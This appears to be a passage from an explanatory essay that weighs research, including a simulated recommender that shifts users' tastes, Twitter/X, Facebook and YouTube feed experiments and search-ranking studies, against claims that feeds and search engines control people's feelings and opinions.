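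The model fits the finding that people cut their phone use when an app lets them set daily limits, since someone with no inner conflict would have no reason to limit herself. Its most doubtful assumption is that the reflective side is always right. A nurse may enjoy an hour of silly videos after a night shift, even if she would disapprove of it when planning her week.

### Changing what people like

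In this model, the user's tastes don't change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the stronger claim that a system can raise engagement by changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) explains why this could work. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to move users towards those tastes.

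Suppose a feed shows a user one post in each of two rounds. A calm post gets 0.5 clicks on average whenever it appears. An outraged post gets 0.4 the first time and 0.7 each time after that, because the user has got used to outrage. A system that maximises the next click shows a calm post in the first round. The user is still not used to outrage, so the system shows another calm post in the second, for a total of 1.0 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks shows outraged posts in both rounds and gets 1.1, because it loses 0.1 clicks in the first round but gains 0.2 in the second. Over ten rounds, outraged posts would get 6.7 clicks and calm posts 5.0, so a system that maximises clicks over more rounds has more to gain from changing the user.

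To steer its user, the software only has to learn from its records that people who saw certain posts early on clicked more later, which doesn't require a concept of outrage or taste.

A system that maximises the next click can also make matters worse. If the user picks up a taste for outrage from a friend or a television channel, the system will keep showing them outrage, because it is now more likely to get the next click (0.7 against 0.5). Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work in which short-sighted systems also influenced users in undesirable ways.

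A feed that taught someone to love opera could produce the same engagement figures, since she might be bored on the first evening and gripped on the second. Engagement figures can't be used to tell education from manipulation, so anyone who wants to prevent bad changes needs another standard for recognising them.

### A simulated feed

Carroll and colleagues choose two patterns of taste change that they consider fairly safe and flag large departures from them, without trying to define a good change. In one pattern, people keep the tastes they started with. In the other, their tastes develop as they would if the feed showed random posts, which approximates having no recommender system. Both patterns have obvious faults as ideals. For example, a system that froze people's tastes would keep someone who dislikes opera from ever coming to like it. Carroll and colleagues accept this and add up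 several imperfect measures because they don't trust any one of them.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. Users whose tastes reached either of two other points were set to choose more consistently, so they were easier to satisfy. A rule adapted from economics moved each user's taste towards whatever would be convenient given the posts that user expected to see.

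The researchers then trained one system to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole series of posts. They trained a third like the second, but with a penalty for departing from the two safe patterns. The table shows the total engagement with each system, and how much people would have valued the posts it chose if their tastes had followed each safe pattern.

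| System | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users' tastes to a single region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, the posts they ended up choosing had a value of about zero. The short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe patterns. It also lowered engagement by about 30% from the long-term system's level, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that a company selling advertising would certainly notice.

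They also trained a model to predict changes in taste from what users had seen and chosen, which is the kind of data a real company has. It ranked the long-term systems with and without the penalty in the correct order, but it overrated the system without one. When they trained that system on simulated users, the model estimated its combined score on the three measures at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. A company could use such a model to compare feeds before releasing them, but should not rely on it to measure how bad a feed is.

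Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a feed could do better by changing people's tastes, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method will exploit that opportunity when it exists, but not how often it exists in real feeds or how easily real people's tastes change.

Some companies have tried to make their systems plan ahead. Recommender systems traditionally served users' current wishes, but by 2022 companies were increasingly optimising them for long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues cite notable work by YouTube and Meta, among others, and report that this approach significantly improved performance in real use. They also write that the amount of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Feeds can therefore plan ahead, but it is not known whether they have learned to change their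 users' tastes by doing so.

A system that plans months ahead could even protect users somewhat, because driving them away would work against its goal. In Kleinberg's model this protects users very little, since the company does best by keeping the user just short of quitting. Only a comparison of real people with different feeds can show what happens outside a model.

### Tools that work for someone else

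Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking whose interests a tool serves. Most discussions of the extended mind use examples like Otto, who uses his notebook to get to a museum he wants to see. Slaby (2016), in *Mind Invasion*, calls this the "user/resource model" and objects that it leaves out how surroundings shape people without their choosing it.

Slaby's main example is an office intern who at first finds her colleagues' enthusiasm, jokes and long hours strange. A few years later, they seem natural to her, and she is training an intern herself. Slaby calls such a process mind *invasion* when it goes noticeably against a person's earlier inclinations and harms her in the long run. He mentions online subcultures only in passing, but the term could also apply to a woman who joined a social network to see photographs of her nieces and now quarrels with strangers every night.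 The opera lover's new taste doesn't count as mind invasion because it does her no harm.

These conditions provide a standard that engagement figures do not, although someone still has to judge what harms a person. Slaby also argues that people are never fully formed before technology and institutions begin to shape them. If he is right, people's tastes have no natural course for a feed to disturb, and a random feed is just another influence on them.

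In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett offer a narrower theory. They call scaffolding hostile when it changes the mental demands of a task in a way that undermines the person doing it and serves someone else, who must also play a part in how the scaffolding works. A time-planning app that wastes its user's time may benefit her competitor, but it isn't hostile unless, for example, the competitor recommended it for that purpose.

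Their best examples come from casinos, where a gambler repeatedly decides whether to stop. In 2005 the casino operator Harrah's planned a system that would estimate how much each player could lose before giving up, and send a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers shortly before that "pain point". Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive rewards, such as credits sent straight to the machine. Electronic slot machines also mislead people who try to reason about them. A random number generator decides the result, and the machine then displays reels that suggest better odds than the player has. Near misses appear far more often than they would on a fair mechanical machine.

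A feed presents a similar task, because its user has to decide when she has seen enough, and the company's advertising income depends on how long she stays. The feed can serve both of them while she still wants to read, but their interests diverge in the second phase of Kleinberg's model, when she would rather be doing something else. Timms and Spurrett likewise judge hostility relative to a particular task, so the same feed could be hostile at some times of day and not at others. Timms's *Hostile Scaffolding (MA Dissertation)* adds Twitter's game-like rewards to the list of hostile cases.

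Sterelny thought that such manipulation would rarely pay outside one-to-one dealings. Someone who falsified a public train map couldn't know whom he would mislead and couldn't profit from it. Timms and Spurrett answer that social media companies, like casinos, know a great deal about the people they influence, and that social media users carry the necessary equipment in their pockets. A mistake in a train map is also more likely to be noticed, because thousands of passengers use the same map, while nobody else sees a user's personal feed.

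The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks compare phones to parasites. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, they explain that a parasite, such as a head louse, lives closely with a host of another species and benefits while harming it. In Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown says that some apps now serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. She thinks the relationship began as a helpful one but has since worsened, and she calls it parasitic "at least some of the time".

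That qualification is important because lice don't benefit their hosts, while a phone stores its owner's contacts and helps her find her way home. Downes (2025) summarises Brown and Brooks's position as treating phones as "symbiotic partners" that can bring benefits as well as harms. A phone may help its owner while also steering her towards choices that somebody else has selected.

Brown told ANU Reporter, in *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, that the lack of friction between people and their phones makes phones useful but can also be exploited. Clark's transparent tools, which people use without noticing them, have the same weakness. Brown doubts that people can solve the problem by putting their phones down, because they have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation, and the exploitation is often hard to see.

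### A bad merger or an outside influence

One creature can control another without merging with it, which weakens the argument in Altman's post that the merge has started because phones and feeds control people. Timms and Spurrett describe how English reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick in their nest, partly because its begging calls are so effective. The chick remains a separate bird and controls the warblers through what they see and hear. When experimenters played the calls beside the warblers' own young, the parents brought them more food too.

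Something can get inside the brain without becoming part of the mind. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* opens with the cigarette, which manufacturers have refined in ways that harmfully change how people consume nicotine. The nicotine reaches the brain and produces a craving that is part of the smoker's mind, but this doesn't make the cigarette part of that mind.

A feed that serves its owner's goals could still be part of its user's mind, because brains also contain parts that work against the person. The impulsive side of Kleinberg's user keeps her scrolling when she wants to stop, and it is as much hers as the reflective side. Fabry and Bruineberg (2022), in *Extended mind-wandering*, argue that using a phone when one should be doing something else has much in common with ordinary mind-wandering, which interrupts people's work even when no company is involved.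 *Précis of Extended Mind-Wandering* notes that such wandering can also be a welcome relief from boredom when a person starts it on purpose.

Biology has even clearer examples. Timms and Spurrett mention the Medea gene in flour beetles, which makes a mother produce a poison that kills any of her young that don't inherit the gene. This reduces her chances of reproducing and improves the gene's chances of spreading, yet the gene is part of her in the ordinary sense.

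However, these examples give no reason to count a feed as part of its user's mind, and feeds meet Clark and Chalmers's four conditions poorly. A wandering mind or a beetle's gene also generally does well or badly along with the creature it belongs to. A feed depends much less on any one user, because a company that wears out one user has millions of others and can quickly test a new version of its feed on them.

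A feed is therefore better understood as an outside influence whose effects can last. In the two-round example, the user has developed a taste for outrage by the second round. That taste is in her mind, so it might well survive if she deleted her account, much as Slaby's office worker might keep her habits after changing jobs. Altman could be right about what has happened to his attention and temper even if he has not merged with anything.

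The choice of description also affects what a government may reasonably do. According to the Cardiff University post on mind extensions, whether devices are parts of us may determine how the law protects them. If a feed's ranking were part of its users' minds, an engineer who cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 would be altering millions of minds, and a law that required the change would interfere with their thoughts. If the ranking is an outside influence, the same law would only regulate a product. Brown's suggestion of legal limits on what these apps can do to their users reflects this second view.

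## Experiments and audits on live feeds

Altman claims that feeds determine how people feel and that search engines decide what they think. Researchers can check these claims because the systems are in daily use. They can run experiments or audits, in which they record what a system shows people and compare it with what a simpler system would have shown. Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experiments on a platform's features generally need the platform's collaboration, which researchers rarely get, so several of the studies below use workarounds such as browser extensions.

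### What Twitter's ranking chose

Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who worked on the simulated feed, also took part in an audit of a real one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

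The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. For political tweets, the differences were larger, at 0.75 and 0.37. Readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected ranking to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. The audit supports the outrage part of Altman's statement that he found himself chasing "the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage".

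However, "determine" is much too strong a word for an effect of this size. By a rough calculation, which of the two feeds a tweet came from would explain only about 2% of the variation in how angry it made people. The audit also measured feelings one tweet at a time, in a survey that made people stop and think about each one. Someone scrolling as usual might hardly notice most tweets and might soon forget the rest.

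For each tweet, the users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They liked the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. Together, these results roughly match the prediction of Kleinberg's model that people can spend more time on a feed without preferring what it shows them.

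Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but the hostility it removed was mostly aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may mind hostility less when it targets their opponents, so a feed built on what they say they want would not necessarily make politics friendlier. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find polite posts from the other side that people would welcome.

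### Moving hostile posts up and down

To find out whether the effects of hostile posts outlast the reading, researchers have to alter people's feeds for some time and question them afterwards. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the company's help. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server before they saw it. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

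For the first three days the extension changed nothing, and about a tenth of the posts people saw were hostile. For the next seven days it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment (727 participants) and added more of them in another (529 participants). Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed as it was.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger was about 5 points out of 100 lower in the group with fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher in the group with more, and sadness moved the same way by about 4 points. In a final survey looking back on the week, the emotions participants reported did not differ significantly.

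Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between the parties. The comparison makes the change sound larger than it is, because the national average moves by less than a degree a year. The estimates are also imprecise. The true gain from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts, while the other saw only 23% more. If every hostile post had the same effect, the first group should have changed about four times as much as the second, but the difference in their results was far smaller. Perhaps the added posts had an especially strong effect because they agreed with the reader's politics, or perhaps the experiments were too small to show the true difference.

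The trial also complicates the idea that platforms profit from outrage. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones. Demoting the hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they reacted. The share of posts that people reposted fell from 0.74% to 0.46%, though the drop may have been due to chance.

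This experiment tested one kind of post, not X's ranking as a whole. It shows that a feed designed to hide political hostility can make people a little warmer towards their opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science*, puts the effect at two points. The experiment doesn't show how much colder X's own ranking had made them.

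### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, run with Meta, that gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of a ranked one for three months around the 2020 American election. *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (Plawiuk, 2023), a repost of a news report, gives the number of volunteers as around 40,000.

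Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how hostile people felt towards the other party, how extreme their views were or how much they knew about politics.

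Other experiments in the same project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and measured no effect on any of eight attitudes. Another team removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the political news they saw without detectably changing their political opinions.

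If feeds determined what people think, at least one of these changes should have moved opinion noticeably. But an election campaign may be a bad time to look for such an effect, because most people have already chosen a side and hear about politics from many other sources. The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds and shared posts from them, so participants with a chronological feed still saw some posts that the algorithm had first shown to their friends.

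### The dispute over the emergency changes

Facebook's algorithm also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The control group kept the normal feed, so the changes altered what Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with. About 50 of the experiment's 90 days came after election day.

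Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that users with the ranked feed saw 41% less untrustworthy content than users with the chronological one. If the 24% fall were undone, they would see about 22% less. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, but it suggests that the emergency changes explain much of the difference, though not all of it.

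Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editor thought the paper needed no correction but wanted people who cited it to know about the problem. Wagner had called the studies rigorous but complained that Meta "set the agenda".

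The dispute is mainly about how much misinformation people saw, but it also bears less directly on their opinions. If Meta had temporarily reduced the misinformation in its ranked feed, people who left that feed would have avoided less of it, and the experiment would have been less likely to detect a benefit from leaving.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues could only take ranking away from people who had already used it, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested adding it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the 4,965 Americans in the study had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They then compared those who had to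 switch with those who had started on the same feed and stayed.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations. On the political questions, positive numbers mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
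| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. A small sample can't explain this, because the comparison that tested switching it off had about three times as many participants. The effects of switching it on were modest. For example, 25% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological one.

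Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because of the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative political activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already follow them, so switching it off would change less. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in opinions on Facebook.

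It is a good explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the study's total sample size suggests, because the researchers could see whom people followed only if they had shared their account names. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the gap is roughly ten people. People who had actively chosen a chronological feed may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by caring more about controlling what they see. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but it couldn't account for traits the researchers hadn't measured.

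Some people's opinions may have shifted because they saw less reporting. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, where entertainers and political activists took much of their place. The share of conservative posts differed less, at about 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the ranked one. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing less reporting from the effect of seeing more activists.

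The two experiments on X made very different changes to feeds, which may explain why their results on hostility between the parties seem to disagree. Hostility changed when Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds, but not when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on or off. Piccardi's extension removed nearly all the hostile posts and little else, whereas switching the algorithm changes thousands of posts of every kind, including many about football or films.

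The study is also the best test here of whether X's ranking affects how people feel about their lives, and it found no significant effect after seven weeks. Together with the surveys in Piccardi's trial, this suggests that a feed can make people angrier while they read it without making them noticeably less satisfied with life. These results don't rule out larger effects on teenagers or on people who use X far more than most.

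Musk owned X when the experiment took place, about a year before he endorsed Trump. He need not have intended the shift in opinions, though. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

### Following YouTube's recommendations

Milli and colleagues note research finding that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites, even though the usual fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead them there step by step from ordinary videos. It is hard to tell from viewing records alone how much recommendations affect what people watch, because YouTube bases them on what people have already watched. If a man watches fifty angry videos in a row, the records don't show how many he would have looked for without the recommendations.

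In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots, programs that open videos as a viewer would, to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. They drew on the records of about 88,000 real users. Some bots watched exactly what a real person had watched. Others began with the same videos and then chose only from the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real viewers, especially when they had started with the history of a heavily partisan viewer. They should have ended up with more partisan videos if the recommendations were pulling people towards extremes. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the earlier history after about 30 videos.

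This is strong evidence against a general pull towards extremes on YouTube during that period. We can't infer much from it about the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Bots can show what YouTube offers, but because they have no feelings or opinions, they can't show how tempting a thumbnail is to a lonely 15-year-old or whether anyone's opinions changed.

In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people to test whether video recommendations change political opinions. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and gave some people politically slanted recommendations and others balanced ones. Even heavy slanting had little effect on people's views about policy. The researchers' main reservation was the short exposure. Seeing a few slanted videos on an unfamiliar site is a poor substitute for two years of recommendations on one's own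 account, which are tailored to what the user finds hard to resist.

### The order of search results

Evidence that search engines could decide what people think comes mainly from Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who published five experiments in 2015 with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants spent up to 15 minutes using an imitation search engine to read about a past election for prime minister of Australia, which few of them knew anything about. Everyone could find the same web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring the opponent first. The ordering shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and many people showed no sign of noticing it.

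The 20% is a relative increase in a candidate's supporters. If 50 people out of 100 would have voted for her before searching, 60 would afterwards. In one large American experiment the increase was 37%, which would take her from 50 supporters to between 68 and 69. The effect was smaller among Indian voters about to vote in a real election, as one would expect if they already knew something about the candidates.

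Epstein and Robertson replicated the effect with other colleagues in 2017 and found an increase of 39%. A warning that the results were biased reduced it to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. Alternating between pages for each candidate eliminated it, but the problems critics see in feeds have no such simple remedy.

A preregistered 2021 study by Tim Draws and colleagues makes the effect of order itself less certain. They showed a balanced set of search results to people with mild opinions on debated topics, and varied how biased the order was. The order made no difference to how far opinions moved, but people did seem to move towards whichever view was more common among the pages they read. Top results may therefore matter mostly because people read them and stop, not because coming first makes an argument more persuasive.

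None of these experiments shows that a real search engine has favoured a candidate. In a 2023 study of Google searches during two American elections, Robertson and colleagues found that people chose more partisan and less reliable news than Google had shown them. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that the order of results can influence political beliefs, but they also cite studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on Google or YouTube.

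Altman's sentence is closest to the truth when people have no opinion of their own and no other source, as when they look up the opening hours of an unfamiliar pharmacy. A search engine has much less influence on someone's view of a president she has been arguing about for years. Many important questions fall between these extremes, such as which candidate for county judge is honest, and on these most voters would probably accept whatever they read on the first two pages.

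### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles ruled for a 20-year-old woman who blamed her mental health problems on an addiction to social media. Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that the jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and decided that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) lists $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The jury made Meta responsible for 70% of the compensatory damages and YouTube for the rest, according to Good Morning America.

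The verdict concerned one woman, and the jury did not decide that social media addicts young people in general. Nor did it have to find that anyone meant to addict her, because in California consciously disregarding a danger can be enough for punitive damages. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes thousands of similar lawsuits, in which the claim that the companies intentionally design their platforms to addict the young remains an allegation. It adds that the long deliberations show how hard it is to say how much of a young person's distress social media has caused. Google's spokesperson said the case had misunderstood YouTube, which he called a streaming platform and not a social media site. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child-safety case, as TheWrap's *Jury Orders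 Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* reports.

The verdict can be consistent with the experiments, because a small average effect can include a few people who suffer badly, and their harm may barely show in a survey of thousands. But jurors hear competing accounts of one person's life and can't observe how it would have gone without Instagram, so their finding is weak evidence about other users. The finding also wasn't based on ranking alone, because a platform's design includes other features, such as notifications and autoplay.

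### People who were never in the study

All the experiments share a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't remove. They change what a small share of a platform's users see and leave the rest of the platform as it was. If ranking has already led politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Both feeds in Milli's audit would then contain more anger than they would without ranking, and comparing them would miss the shared increase. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the published version of the audit, makes the same point about the Facebook experiment.

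People who have never opened X may be affected too, because they vote in the same elections and read newspapers whose reporters spend much of their time on it. So researchers can't easily find an unaffected population for comparison. Countries without social media, and the United States before Facebook, differ from the United States today in too many other ways.

Given these gaps, the real effects could be smaller or larger than those measured. Milli and colleagues note that hostility could build up as people learn to write what the algorithm rewards, but that the immediate reactions they measured may also fade. Platforms can also change their algorithms at any time without telling anyone, so even a perfect experiment on X in 2023 would describe a system that may no longer exist.

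### Control or influence

In experiments that compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, ranking influenced people's feelings and opinions, but weakly for most individuals. If feeds controlled feelings and opinions, the changes should have been large and reliable. The largest effect on feelings was a fairly small increase in anger, measured tweet by tweet. On Facebook and Instagram, three months without ranking did not significantly change any political attitude. On X, switching the algorithm on changed some opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation, mostly among Republicans and independents, who were presumably more inclined to agree with conservative posts.

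Most of these experiments compare one feed with another, so they might miss an effect that all feeds share. Trials in which people left Facebook or Instagram altogether help detect such an effect, and they also found small average changes in mood. The evidence comes closest to showing control over people's time. Ranking kept people on Facebook, Instagram and X for longer or made them less likely to cut back. This fits Altman's complaint that he had trouble stopping much better than it fits his claim that feeds determine how he feels.

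Weak influence on individuals can still matter a great deal to a country. If five voters in every hundred changed their minds about a candidate, that would decide most close elections. Whoever sets the weights in a ranking formula may therefore have real political power without controlling any individual user, as newspaper owners have long had.

These results don't show whether people have merged with their feeds, and even much larger effects would not have settled the question. The experiments measure how an output changes when an input changes, and that change would be the same whether the feed was part of the user's mind or an outside source that responded closely to the user.

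The accounts that people began to follow on X are a little more like Otto's notebook. A user chooses each of them, and the list keeps shaping what she reads after the algorithm that suggested them is turned off. But the list records whom she wants to hear from rather than what she believes, and she still has to read the posts and decide what she thinks of them. In that respect, it is more like a newspaper subscription than like Otto's entry for the museum.
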